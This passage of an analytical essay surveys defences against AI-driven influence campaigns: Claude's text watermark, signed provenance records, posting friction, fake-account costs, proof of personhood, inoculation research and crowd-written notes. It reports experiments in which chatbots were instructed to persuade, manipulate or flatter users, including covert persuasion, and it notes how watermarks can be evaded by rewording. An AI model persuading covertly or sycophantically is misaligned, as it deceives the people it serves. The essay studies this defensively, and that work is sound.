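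GeekWire contrasts the watermark with detection software that relies on writing style, since a watermark detector runs "a statistical test with a computable error rate". This is an advantage because, if the method works as designed, its operator can calculate how often human writing will trigger the detector by chance. But neither of Anthropic's explanations gives an error rate, and Every notes that the company hasn't published its scoring thresholds. Only testing can show how often the detector misses text that someone has shortened or reworded.

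Google tested SynthID-Text on almost 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated watermarked answers as highly as unwatermarked ones, according to CEPA, a think tank. OpenAI has outlined similar plans, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, who has worked as a researcher at OpenAI.

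Ordinary readers cannot yet check Claude's text watermark. In early December 2026 Anthropic was offering its detector only to selected organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, so everyone else had to trust the company's answer about its own product. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule*, reports that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. The Code permits such limits for plain text until better methods arrive, because weak results could mislead people. According to the Code, uncontrolled access to a detector can also endanger the watermark, since a campaign could keep editing a post until the detector no longer flagged it.

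### Masnick's objection

In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site, argues that the rule burdens the wrong people, because honest users mostly leave the watermark in and deceivers have every reason to remove it. He thinks Europe legislated against a flood of deepfakes that never became much of a problem. He adds that many people are hostile to any use of AI, and that a watermark gives them a way to accuse others. Because the mark shows only whether AI was used at all, a writer who asked for help with editing looks the same as one who had a chatbot write everything.

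Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can attach even to text Claude has only proofread, although the EU AI Act exempts such editing. An article written entirely by AI, however, can still go without a visible label under the exemption for editorial review.

Watermarks will probably rarely expose people who use AI only for light proofreading. Suppose a model using the green-list method corrects 15 words in a 500-word essay, and all 15 corrections happen to be green. The other 485 words are the writer's own, and about half will be green by chance. The essay then has 257 or 258 green words, compared with the 250 expected by chance. This gives a z-score of about 0.7, too low to distinguish from luck. Anthropic makes the same point about its own method, and Masnick concedes that text AI has only processed is less likely to show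 the mark.

His objection is stronger for heavier editing, and strongest for translation. When someone writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the result can carry a full watermark even though every idea came from the writer. CEPA cites a British Council estimate that about four people have learned English as an additional language for every native speaker. Many of those learners have good reason to use AI this way, and a detector cannot distinguish their work from an essay whose ideas came from Claude.

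CREATe, a copyright research centre, considers it reasonable, given the scale, not to separate text that AI wrote from text it helped with. The watermark works on individual word choices, which don't record whose idea a sentence expressed. This is a fair defence of the engineering, but it doesn't help the accused translator. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two academics who helped to lead the drafting of the Code deny that watermarks make AI writing worse. Masnick, however, had said he was not very worried about that.

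Restricted access partly addresses his fear, because a hostile stranger cannot currently run Claude's detector on someone's blog. But universities and news organisations can also apply to use it, and an accusation from one of them could lead to a student losing a degree or a journalist losing a job. They would need to treat a positive result as a reason to ask how the person used AI, never as proof of misconduct. Such a test is still likely to be fairer than a teacher's hunch or a style detector.

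Masnick's claim that deepfakes are a minor problem is harder to judge. He writes that people have rightly called out most AI-altered material, but nobody can count the fakes that went unnoticed. The case for marking text is also weak, because in the experiments on AI-identity labels, people who knew that an AI had written an argument usually found it about as persuasive as people who did not. Even a perfect watermark that every reader saw would therefore do little to weaken a good argument. Watermarks are more promising as a way for investigators to connect accounts that belong to one campaign, but campaigns can avoid this by using an unmarked model.

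Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) observes that deepfakes, scams and content moderation pose many different detection problems. A bank checking a voice on the phone and a platform looking for a network of fake accounts need different evidence, and a mark that only indicates that AI was involved may serve neither well.

### Certifying the genuine

Signed records may be more useful for proving that something is authentic than for exposing fakes. Honest publishers have a reason to certify their photographs, but catching fakes depends on forgers using tools that mark their output. If a politician dismisses a damaging photograph as a deepfake, a newspaper with an unbroken record from the camera onwards has a strong reply. Masnick regards such false claims as a bigger problem than deepfakes that fool people, though he adds that the claims usually fail.

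An author can sign an article to prove that it came from them and that nobody has altered it, but the signature cannot show how they wrote it, because text has no equivalent of the camera. Schemes that certify writing as human-made have to decide how much AI help to allow. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) notes that one of them, ProudlyHuman, would disregard minor uses of AI, and that under a strict standard almost nobody could claim AI-free writing unless they used a manual typewriter.

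Certification can also hurt people who publish without it. A witness may have an old phone that cannot sign photographs. A dissident may remove the record because it shows the time, place and device, which could lead the police to them. Someone else may receive genuine footage through a messaging app that discarded the record. If audiences come to regard unsigned pictures as fake, these people lose credibility, while a government press office with new cameras gains it. The companies that decide which certificates to trust would also gain influence over whose evidence people believe.

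Signed records don't restrict speech as long as they are optional and only add information. A platform would restrict speech if it showed unsigned pictures to fewer people. That rule would be content-neutral because it would ignore what the pictures showed, but it would still fall hardest on people who have little money or have good reason to stay anonymous. The standard can accommodate some of them, because a signed record need not name the photographer, and a newsroom that has verified a witness's footage by other means can sign its own copy without revealing the source. A platform can also display valid records without demoting files that lack one. A signature on a file doesn't show that a separate person runs the account that posts it, so a feed in which every file is signed could still contain many fake accounts sharing authentic photographs.

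## Slowing down mass posting and making it cost more

Signed records do not stop fake accounts from posting, so other defences add friction, meaning a delay, prompt, limit or cost that slows posting or sharing without forbidding it. Platforms use some kinds to make people more careful about what they share, and others to make automated accounts expensive to run. Researchers know much more about how friction affects people, but friction aimed at automation matters more against AI swarms, because software can click through a pop-up instantly.

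Unlike a prompt that people can dismiss, a cap on forwarding restricts speech, but it is not censorship if it applies regardless of the message's content.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

Accuracy prompts are the most studied kind of friction. A typical one asks people to judge whether a single neutral headline is accurate before they decide what to share. The theory is that most people want to share accurate news but stop thinking about accuracy while they scroll. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 American participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines fell roughly 10%, from 0.341 to 0.309, while willingness to share true ones did not change significantly. They also describe the result as a 72%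 rise in "sharing discernment", the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines. This percentage is much larger because the gap was only about 0.05 to begin with.

The prompts mainly discouraged people from sharing headlines that already looked implausible, so they do little about falsehoods that people believe. In the eight experiments that checked whether participants were paying attention, the prompts had no detectable effect on the third who failed most of the checks, and people scrolling through a feed may be no more attentive than they were.

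Later tests mostly confirm that accuracy prompts have a small effect. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated one of the experiments and found no effect among 701 people, then a small effect after adding 882 more. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* brought together researchers who disagreed about whether the prompts work on Republicans. Across 21 experiments, the prompts improved Republicans' sharing decisions in all 70 versions of the analysis. In an experiment on Facebook Messenger, *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* found that the prompts reduced the sharing of misinformation by 4.9%.

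These experiments mostly asked people what they would share. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports what people did share in an experiment on 33 million Facebook users. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, showed a randomly chosen group accuracy reminders in place of about three ads over three weeks. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, 2.6% fewer shared any in the hour after the first reminder. Few of them would have done so in any given hour, so the reminder prevented about one person in 1,750 from sharing misinformation. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks.

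Repeating the reminders seems to help. On Twitter, a separate team showed people about three a day for more than a week, and the chance that they shared links to low-quality sites fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. The team used 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. But effects this small are easy to confuse with noise. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* describes ad campaigns that targeted 967,640 Twitter users with either a warning about emotional manipulation or a control video. The warning made no meaningful difference to what people shared, and measuring over one hour instead of 6 or 24 could produce opposite but statistically significant results.

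*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated giving every user accuracy prompts. The model, based on Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, reduced the probability of sharing posts from untrustworthy sources by 10%. The average user made only 0.3 fewer retweets a month, and audiences remained as segregated as before.

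Interrupting people just before they share something may work better. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested nudges on people who had already chosen to share disinformation. After a nudge that distracted them, 66% still shared it, compared with 70% after a nudge to consider someone else's perspective and 78% after an existing type of nudge. The study compared each person's choices before and after the nudge, so some may have changed their minds because they had a second chance to decide. Facebook and Twitter have also prompted people to open an article before sharing it, which takes only a few seconds.

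These prompts can slow an AI campaign only if it depends on real people to spread its posts. Even then, a reminder about accuracy gives people little reason not to share accurate claims, and the persuasive chatbots in earlier experiments relied mostly on those.

### Limits on forwarding and resharing

WhatsApp has imposed stronger friction by limiting forwarding. In July 2018 it set a limit of 20 chats at a time and tested a limit of five in India, then extended the limit of five worldwide in January 2019. The Jakarta Post's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70 following introduction of forwarding* (2020) reports the company's estimate that this reduced forwarding by 25%. In April 2020, WhatsApp limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time. The number of such messages fell by 70% within about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees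 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted chats, so nobody knows whether misinformation fell more than useful health advice.

The size of a forwarding limit matters because forwarding compounds. If one member of each group forwards a message to five new groups, it reaches 5 groups, then 25, then 125. With a limit of one chat, it reaches only one new group at each step. But if five members of each group forward it under that limit, the number of groups again grows fivefold. A limit therefore works best on messages that few people want to pass on.

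de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, reached a similar conclusion about the limit of five. They tracked 784,000 different images in public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, and used a model of disease transmission to simulate how content spreads. The limit delayed content considerably but did not stop the most viral material. A delay can still be useful, because about 80% of the images that reached more than one group circulated for no more than two days. Others were still appearing two months later.

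During the 2020 US election, Facebook tested a measure stronger than friction by removing all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News But Do Not Detectably Affect*). Content from untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% of what these users saw to 2.5% (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). They also saw less political news of every kind and knew less about the news afterwards. The researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes.

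This is fairly strong evidence that limiting reshares for a few months does little to change an individual's politics. Since most people were still resharing posts, it does not show what would happen if a platform removed reshares for everyone. Only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation took part, and the experiment predates AI swarms. Changing feeds in other ways may do slightly more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that six months of altered feeds slightly reduced hostility between supporters of opposing parties. Still, the Facebook result makes it hard to argue that society needs strict limits on resharing, since the limits did not detectably improve people's opinions and reduced their knowledge of the news.

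### Making fake accounts expensive

The obvious way to slow automated posting is a rate limit, a cap on how often an account may post. But an AI swarm can spread its posts over more accounts, each posting no more than an enthusiastic person would. A rate limit therefore works only if accounts are expensive. The account cost per post is roughly

price of an account ÷ (posts per day × days before the platform removes it)

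An account that costs 10 cents and posts ten times a day for 30 days adds about 0.03 cents to the cost of each post. Limiting accounts to one post a day would raise that to only about 0.3 cents and would annoy many real users.

Platforms already try to make accounts harder to obtain by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors get round this check with "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, describes an index of what these vendors charge. In the year to July 2025, verification cost an average of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Averaged across platforms, the price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. When the researchers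 tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90%.

The table uses these prices to estimate what a swarm of 10,000 accounts would cost. The estimate assumes that each account posts ten times a day, for a total of 3 million posts a month, and that the AI costs a hundredth of a cent per post, or $300 a month. It also assumes, pessimistically for the operator, that the platform removes every account by the end of the month, so the operator has to buy them all again. The table leaves out the cost of staff and of the internet connections that disguise where the accounts are.

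The comparison uses a round, illustrative advertising price of $5 per thousand views. The last column gives the average number of human views per post at which the swarm, including a $1 monthly fee per account, would cost as much as buying the same number of views through advertising.

| Phone check | Monthly cost without a fee | Monthly cost with a $1 fee | Views per post at which advertising costs the same |
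|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $10,300 | 0.7 |
| $0.10 (average for X) | $1,300 | $11,300 | 0.8 |
| $0.26 (US average) | $2,900 | $12,900 | 0.9 |
| $4.93 (Japanese average) | $49,600 | $59,600 | 4.0 |

If each post got 20 views on average, the same 60 million views would cost $300,000 in advertising, compared with $11,300 for a swarm on X that paid the fee. The fee would make the swarm more expensive than advertising only if hardly anyone saw its posts, which is possible because new accounts have few followers. Buying fake views could hide how few people saw the posts, but fake views don't persuade voters. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 finding that about €10 buys 90,000 of them.

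Reaching many people cheaply also may not influence them much. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* describes an experiment in which removing political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on turnout or how much people liked the candidates. A swarm's false consensus might persuade people more than ads do, but nobody has measured that.

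Even so, a one-dollar monthly fee would raise the swarm's costs from $300 to $10,300 on a platform without phone checks. That could deter pranksters and small-time spammers, but not a government or a well-funded campaign. Most of the money would come from honest users. On a platform with 100 million real accounts and 5 million fake ones, real users would pay $100 million a month and the operators of fake accounts would pay $5 million. The fee would also exclude people who can't pay online.

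The payment record might deter operators more than the fee. Ten thousand accounts paid for with the same card are easy to connect, so an operator would need many cards, perhaps stolen ones. But the same record could also identify a dissident who posts anonymously.

A less burdensome alternative is to let users accept financial responsibility for the truth of particular posts. In *Truth Warrants*, Nichols (2025) found that giving users this option raised the quality of the news they shared. However, someone would have to decide which posts were true, so this cost depends on a post's content.

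Governments can also target the trade in fake accounts. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Such a law raises an operator's costs without restricting what anyone says. But one country's law has a limited effect on Facebook or X, where an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing. When Russia banned registering accounts on other people's behalf, vendors stopped selling verifications for Russian numbers but kept selling them for other countries.

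National rules may matter more for WhatsApp and Telegram, where people can see which country a phone number comes from. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The Cambridge researchers suspect that influence operations increased demand. But The Jerusalem Post reports that an American number for WhatsApp costs only about $3. If a chatbot used it for 100 conversations before WhatsApp blocked it, the number would add about three cents to the cost of each. Slowing down posting or making it more expensive does even less to limit manipulation by chatbots that people choose to consult, because the user starts the conversation.

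### One person, one account

A phone number is a poor test of whether an account belongs to a separate person, because one operator can buy thousands. Proof of personhood is an attempt to test this directly. The simplest method is to show every platform a passport, but that would tell the platform who everyone is. Cryptography can in principle enforce one account per person without revealing a name:

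1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has no credential yet.
2. The applicant's phone creates a long random secret, *s*. The issuer signs it using a "blind" signature, a method of signing something without seeing it.
3. To open an account on platform *p*, the phone calculates *n* = H(*s*, *p*). H is a hash function, which turns its inputs into a string that nobody can feasibly work back from. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that *n* comes from a secret the issuer signed without revealing the secret.
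4. The platform looks for an existing account with the same *n*, and refuses to open a second one if it finds a match.

The same person always gets the same *n* on one platform, so a second attempt fails. On another platform, that person gets an unrelated string, so the two companies cannot use *n* to match their users. The issuer never saw *s*, so it cannot calculate *n* either.

However, the credential only shows that a person enrolled, not that the person writes the posts. People could rent theirs to an operator and let an AI do the writing. Renting 10,000 credentials for a month at an imagined $5 each would cost $50,000, about as much as 10,000 phone checks at Japanese prices. But the operator would need 10,000 participants, any of whom could talk to a journalist, while a SIM farm only needs to buy more cards.

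Thieves can also steal credentials. Rechecking people from time to time limits how long a stolen credential remains useful, but every honest user has to repeat the check. *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, an expert report that the British regulator Ofcom published without endorsing its views, similarly says that verification can greatly reduce unauthorised access to accounts but may inconvenience legitimate users.

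The issuer also has to be honest. A government that issues credentials could enrol thousands of people who do not exist, and governments run some of the influence operations this system is supposed to stop. If platforms accept several issuers to avoid depending on one, a person may be able to collect a credential from each. Some people would have no credential because they lack the documents issuers require.

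Schroeder and colleagues propose a version of this approach for AI swarms. Platforms would verify people but let them post anonymously, recheck them periodically to limit account hijacking, and perhaps charge a symbolic subscription fee. They argue that stronger evidence of identity could make mass manipulation more expensive without silencing anyone. But they also call proof of personhood "no panacea", because millions of people online lack identification, biometric checks such as face or iris scans threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Their aim of making attacks harder and riskier, rather than impossible, is reasonable, but their article doesn't test how much the measures would reduce a swarm's influence.

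### Real crowds and anonymous speakers

Friction that applies regardless of a message's content can still affect some speakers more than others. Schroeder and colleagues warn that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts, which makes it hard to distinguish from a coordinated campaign. If 50,000 people each post twice about a police shooting, a cap on the total number of posts about it would affect them all, while a cap on posts per account would affect almost none of them. A waiting period for new accounts would silence people who joined that day to describe what they saw, but a swarm operator could avoid it by registering accounts months earlier. A delay of a few hours can ruin a protest organised for the same evening but hardly matters to a year-long campaign.

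A neutral measure can also become selective when someone chooses who receives it. The accuracy reminders on Twitter did not mention any particular claim, but the researchers selected one group of users because they had shared hashtags linked to an anti-vaccination protest in Ottawa. That was reasonable in an experiment on people likely to share low-quality content. If a government required platforms to slow down the same users, it would burden people for their political views. A prompt's wording can also single out certain content. *Good news or bad news?* describes a prompt that warned high school students that positive stories were more likely to be false. The prompt made them less willing to share misinformation, but also slightly less willing to share true stories.

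Identity checks are the most dangerous form of friction for people who need anonymity. Real-name rules may deter bots, but they also expose dissidents and whistleblowers. A cryptographic credential is safer, but police who seize a phone and extract its secret can calculate the owner's *n* for every platform. Any platform that cooperates can then find the account. The owner's internet address may also identify them without the credential. Limiting each person to one account also makes a ban nearly permanent, which gives the platform more power over anyone it removes by mistake.

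Making verification optional would protect people who cannot risk it. Platforms could let unverified accounts post freely to their followers but limit how many messages they can send to strangers, which would make it harder for a swarm to enter new communities. Readers could also choose whether to see posts from unverified accounts. But if platforms showed every unverified post to fewer people by default, anyone who wanted a public audience would have to get verified.

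## Warning people beforehand and correcting falsehoods afterwards

Identity checks and posting limits act on the senders of messages, but a society can also help the recipients through prebunking and counter-speech. Prebunking warns people about a manipulation technique before they meet it, often by showing them a weakened example. Counter-speech answers a message with corrections, context or arguments. Neither restricts speech, because neither blocks, penalises or hides a message. The main risk is that a warning strong enough to protect people from a dishonest chatbot may also make them ignore an honest one.

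### From vaccination to short videos

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could develop resistance to persuasion much as they develop resistance to a disease from a vaccine. His early experiments used beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, because people who have never heard a belief attacked have had no practice defending it. He compared supportive defences, which give people more reasons to hold a belief, with refutational defences, which show them a weak argument against it and then the reply. Komissarov (2026) writes in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that refutational defences have consistently worked better. They give people a sense of threat, because they realise that someone could attack their view, and practice in answering the attack, which in theory could protect a false belief as well as a true one.

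Nobody can predict every false claim, so researchers have shifted from defending particular beliefs to teaching people to recognise techniques. In the browser game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes producing fake news. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) found that the game gave players some resistance to real viral misinformation that used the techniques it taught. They recruited participants through the game's website, though, and most people will never look for such a game.

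Short videos can reach people who aren't looking for them. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. Each video warns viewers, explains the technique and shows a harmless example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In six experiments with 6,464 people, the videos improved recognition of the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, but improved choices about what to share by only 0.10 to 0.34 standard deviations.

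The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and had to pick the technique it used from four options. Across 22,632 answers, viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than similar users who had not seen a video. The effect size was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worth caring about. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05). Every test headline used a technique, so the test could not show whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation in innocent headlines.

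### Doubting falsehoods or doubting everything

Suppose someone believes 70% of the true headlines they see and 40% of the false ones. A lesson that lowers both figures by 20 percentage points makes that person more sceptical, while one that lowers only the second figure improves discernment, the ability to tell true from false. In a feed with 95 true headlines and 5 false ones, the first lesson would make the person stop believing 19 true headlines and only one false one.

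Researchers disagree about which of these changes inoculation produces. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, reports that critics reanalysed data on the games and found that players had become more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A second team collected new data the following year and found the same pattern. Supporters of inoculation replied with a reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) finds that both games and videos helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical or more trusting overall. This is the best evidence for inoculation, although Stafford notes that the supporters ran the experiments themselves.

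Results are weaker when emotional language doesn't indicate whether a headline is false. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The researchers used headlines based on real true and false news, and varied whether each was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people spot it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment improved only when the researchers also prompted people to think about accuracy, and the improvement came from believing more of the true headlines. This makes sense if emotion is a poor guide to truth, since a reader who has learned only to suspect upsetting language may wrongly dismiss an honest report of a massacre.

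People must also remember the lesson while they scroll. In four experiments with 3,832 people, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, placed the emotional-language video partway through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of posts written to test that technique, and not when it used real tweets or included other kinds of manipulation. By contrast, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, found in a British simulation with 2,430 people that inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation more than tags marking it as false did. Wang and colleagues studied emotional posts whether or not they were misinformation, which may explain part of the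 difference. On Twitter itself, the large advertising campaign that warned users about emotional manipulation made no meaningful difference to what they shared.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to teach people to recognise AI-written falsehoods. The researchers had a language model identify the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages, then grouped the tactics into 48 strategies. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories, appeals to fear and invented information appeared together more often than expected by chance.

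The team randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups:

1. No briefing.
2. A reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.
3. A prompt to think about accuracy.
4. A lesson on the strategies and how they combine, with practice.
5. The lesson and the reminder together.

Everyone then rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by AI on a seven-point scale. Discernment was the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims. The combined briefing widened that gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims on topics that people called unfamiliar and by 0.04 for claims on familiar ones. The accuracy prompt produced no detectable gain. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people cynical.

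This is encouraging for breaking news, when no fact-check exists yet, but the benefit is small and the evidence for it comes from a subgroup. People also rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their answers. The completion rate was 85% among those assigned the strategy lessons and 92% among the others.

The same briefings had much larger effects on language models. The combined briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points for GPT-4o-mini. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder made it rate true claims lower but false ones no lower. *Beyond Belief* (2026) also found that most of its warnings and examples made language models more sceptical in general rather than more discerning. Guo and colleagues found that an attacker could use the playbook too, since simulated readers found falsehoods more believable when an AI wrote them with its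 help. Briefing those readers more than cancelled the gain.

### A warning about chatbots

A persuasive chatbot may make accurate claims and use none of the familiar tricks, so training people to spot tricks may not help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) instead warned people about the technology, using the forewarning part of inoculation without the practice. Their short notice said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate.

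They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which the researchers randomly instructed to use either facts or emotional appeals. Participants answered four opinion questions and chose whether $100 should go to an organisation opposing gentrification or one favouring zoning reform. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The chatbots argued against each participant's existing view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle.

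People who weren't warned moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's position. The warning reduced this shift by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 on the 100-point scale. The two figures don't match because the size of the shift without a warning varied greatly between issues.

The warning seemed to work about as well against emotional appeals as against factual ones. Its effect varied no more than chance would explain across 32 estimates, one for each kind of appeal in the housing experiment and 30 for the issues and warnings in the second experiment. But the study had only one estimate for each kind of appeal, both on housing policy, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

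In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue for gave them no detectable extra protection. This matters because disclosing a chatbot's instructions requires an honest operator, whereas a school, a phone maker or a charity can give a general warning. However, participants read the warning immediately before the conversation and gave their opinions again immediately afterwards. Some may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds just after reading that it might manipulate them.

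If the warning halves all AI persuasion, it also halves the effect of accurate information. The chatbots in the large British experiments made mostly accurate claims, and a listener who discounts everything an AI says will learn less from them. Orchinik and Rand measured how far opinions moved, not whether people became better informed. They chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so there was no correct answer to score. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. This suggests the warning did not turn people against AI in general, but someone who trusts AI in general can still dismiss a particular argument that is right.

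Some discounting is sensible. Ten facts that an advocate has picked to support one side are weaker evidence about an issue than ten facts picked at random, so a listener who knows about the selection should change their mind less. All the chatbots in these experiments were advocates. If a chatbot gave a balanced answer about vaccine side effects, the same discount would lead people to undervalue good information, and Orchinik and Rand say that researchers still need to test the warning on beneficial persuasion.

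A smaller experiment suggests that the worry is justified. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 Americans either watched a video about the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes in a game where they played a language model in training. A chatbot then asked them to donate to Save the Children, pay it money for no cause, or book a hotel. The game reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%, with a wide confidence interval of 4% to 65%. The chatbot succeeded less often with the charity request as well as the baseless one, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build general resistance. No real money changed hands, so the donations are only a rough guide to what people would give.

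Warnings can also lower trust without clearly reducing influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less and see it as less objective. But neither the banner nor a stronger warning about harm to relationships detectably reduced people's belief that they had been in the right, or made them more willing to apologise or put things right.

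The contrast is less stark than the title suggests. The warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09, though the second effect was too small to distinguish from chance. It is still possible that the warnings offer modest protection. But they did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and flattery may be harder to discount than a political argument because the listener wants it to be true.

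### Fading, repetition and reach

The YouTube test measured recognition a median of 18 hours after the video, but an election campaign lasts for months. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), inoculation weakens as people forget the lesson, unless someone repeats it. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* similarly describes modest protection that fades fairly quickly without reinforcement. It adds that short videos work as well as long ones, which makes repetition cheaper.

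But people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers about AI errors did not substantially reduce trust, and suggests that people overlook standard banners. Nobody has shown that Orchinik and Rand's warning would still halve persuasion after someone had seen it dozens of times. Warnings might work better if their wording varied and they appeared only when the risk was real.

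Reaching everyone with a warning is affordable but difficult. Each view of the YouTube videos cost about five cents, so one view for each of 250 million adults would cost $12.5 million. But YouTube showed the videos to about 5.4 million people, and fewer than one in five watched for 30 seconds. If only that share of a population absorbed a warning that halved persuasion, total persuasion would fall by about 9%. The people who skip the warning may also need it most.

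A notice inside a chatbot would reach all its users at the right moment, and the timing seems to matter. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on 3,160 people who used a chatbot in daily life. Eight weeks of covert persuasion in favour of a universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The authors attribute the small covert effect to how rarely persuasive conversations arise naturally. If that holds for other issues, warnings can focus on conversations where a chatbot is plainly arguing for something. But an operator using its own chatbot to manipulate people would leave the notice out, so people would need to have been warned elsewhere.

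A law requiring companies to display such a warning would compel speech, though American courts might uphold it if the warning only explained how language models work.

### Notes written by a crowd

Corrections address a particular claim, but they come late. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* adds that fact-checks often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation, and that a falsehood can keep influencing people who have read the correction. Whoever chooses what to correct also gains power. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, describe how several large platforms have moved from professional fact-checkers to notes written by users.

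The best-known system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers propose notes on posts and rate one another's notes, and the public sees a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of X's published method predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the average rating across all notes, and i<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater tends to be. The term f<sub>u</sub> is the rater's position on the main line of disagreement, and f<sub>n</sub> is the note's slant along that line. The software estimates both from patterns in the ratings, without asking raters about their politics. The term i<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness after allowing for slant. A note appears if i<sub>n</sub> passes a threshold, about 0.4 in the published method.

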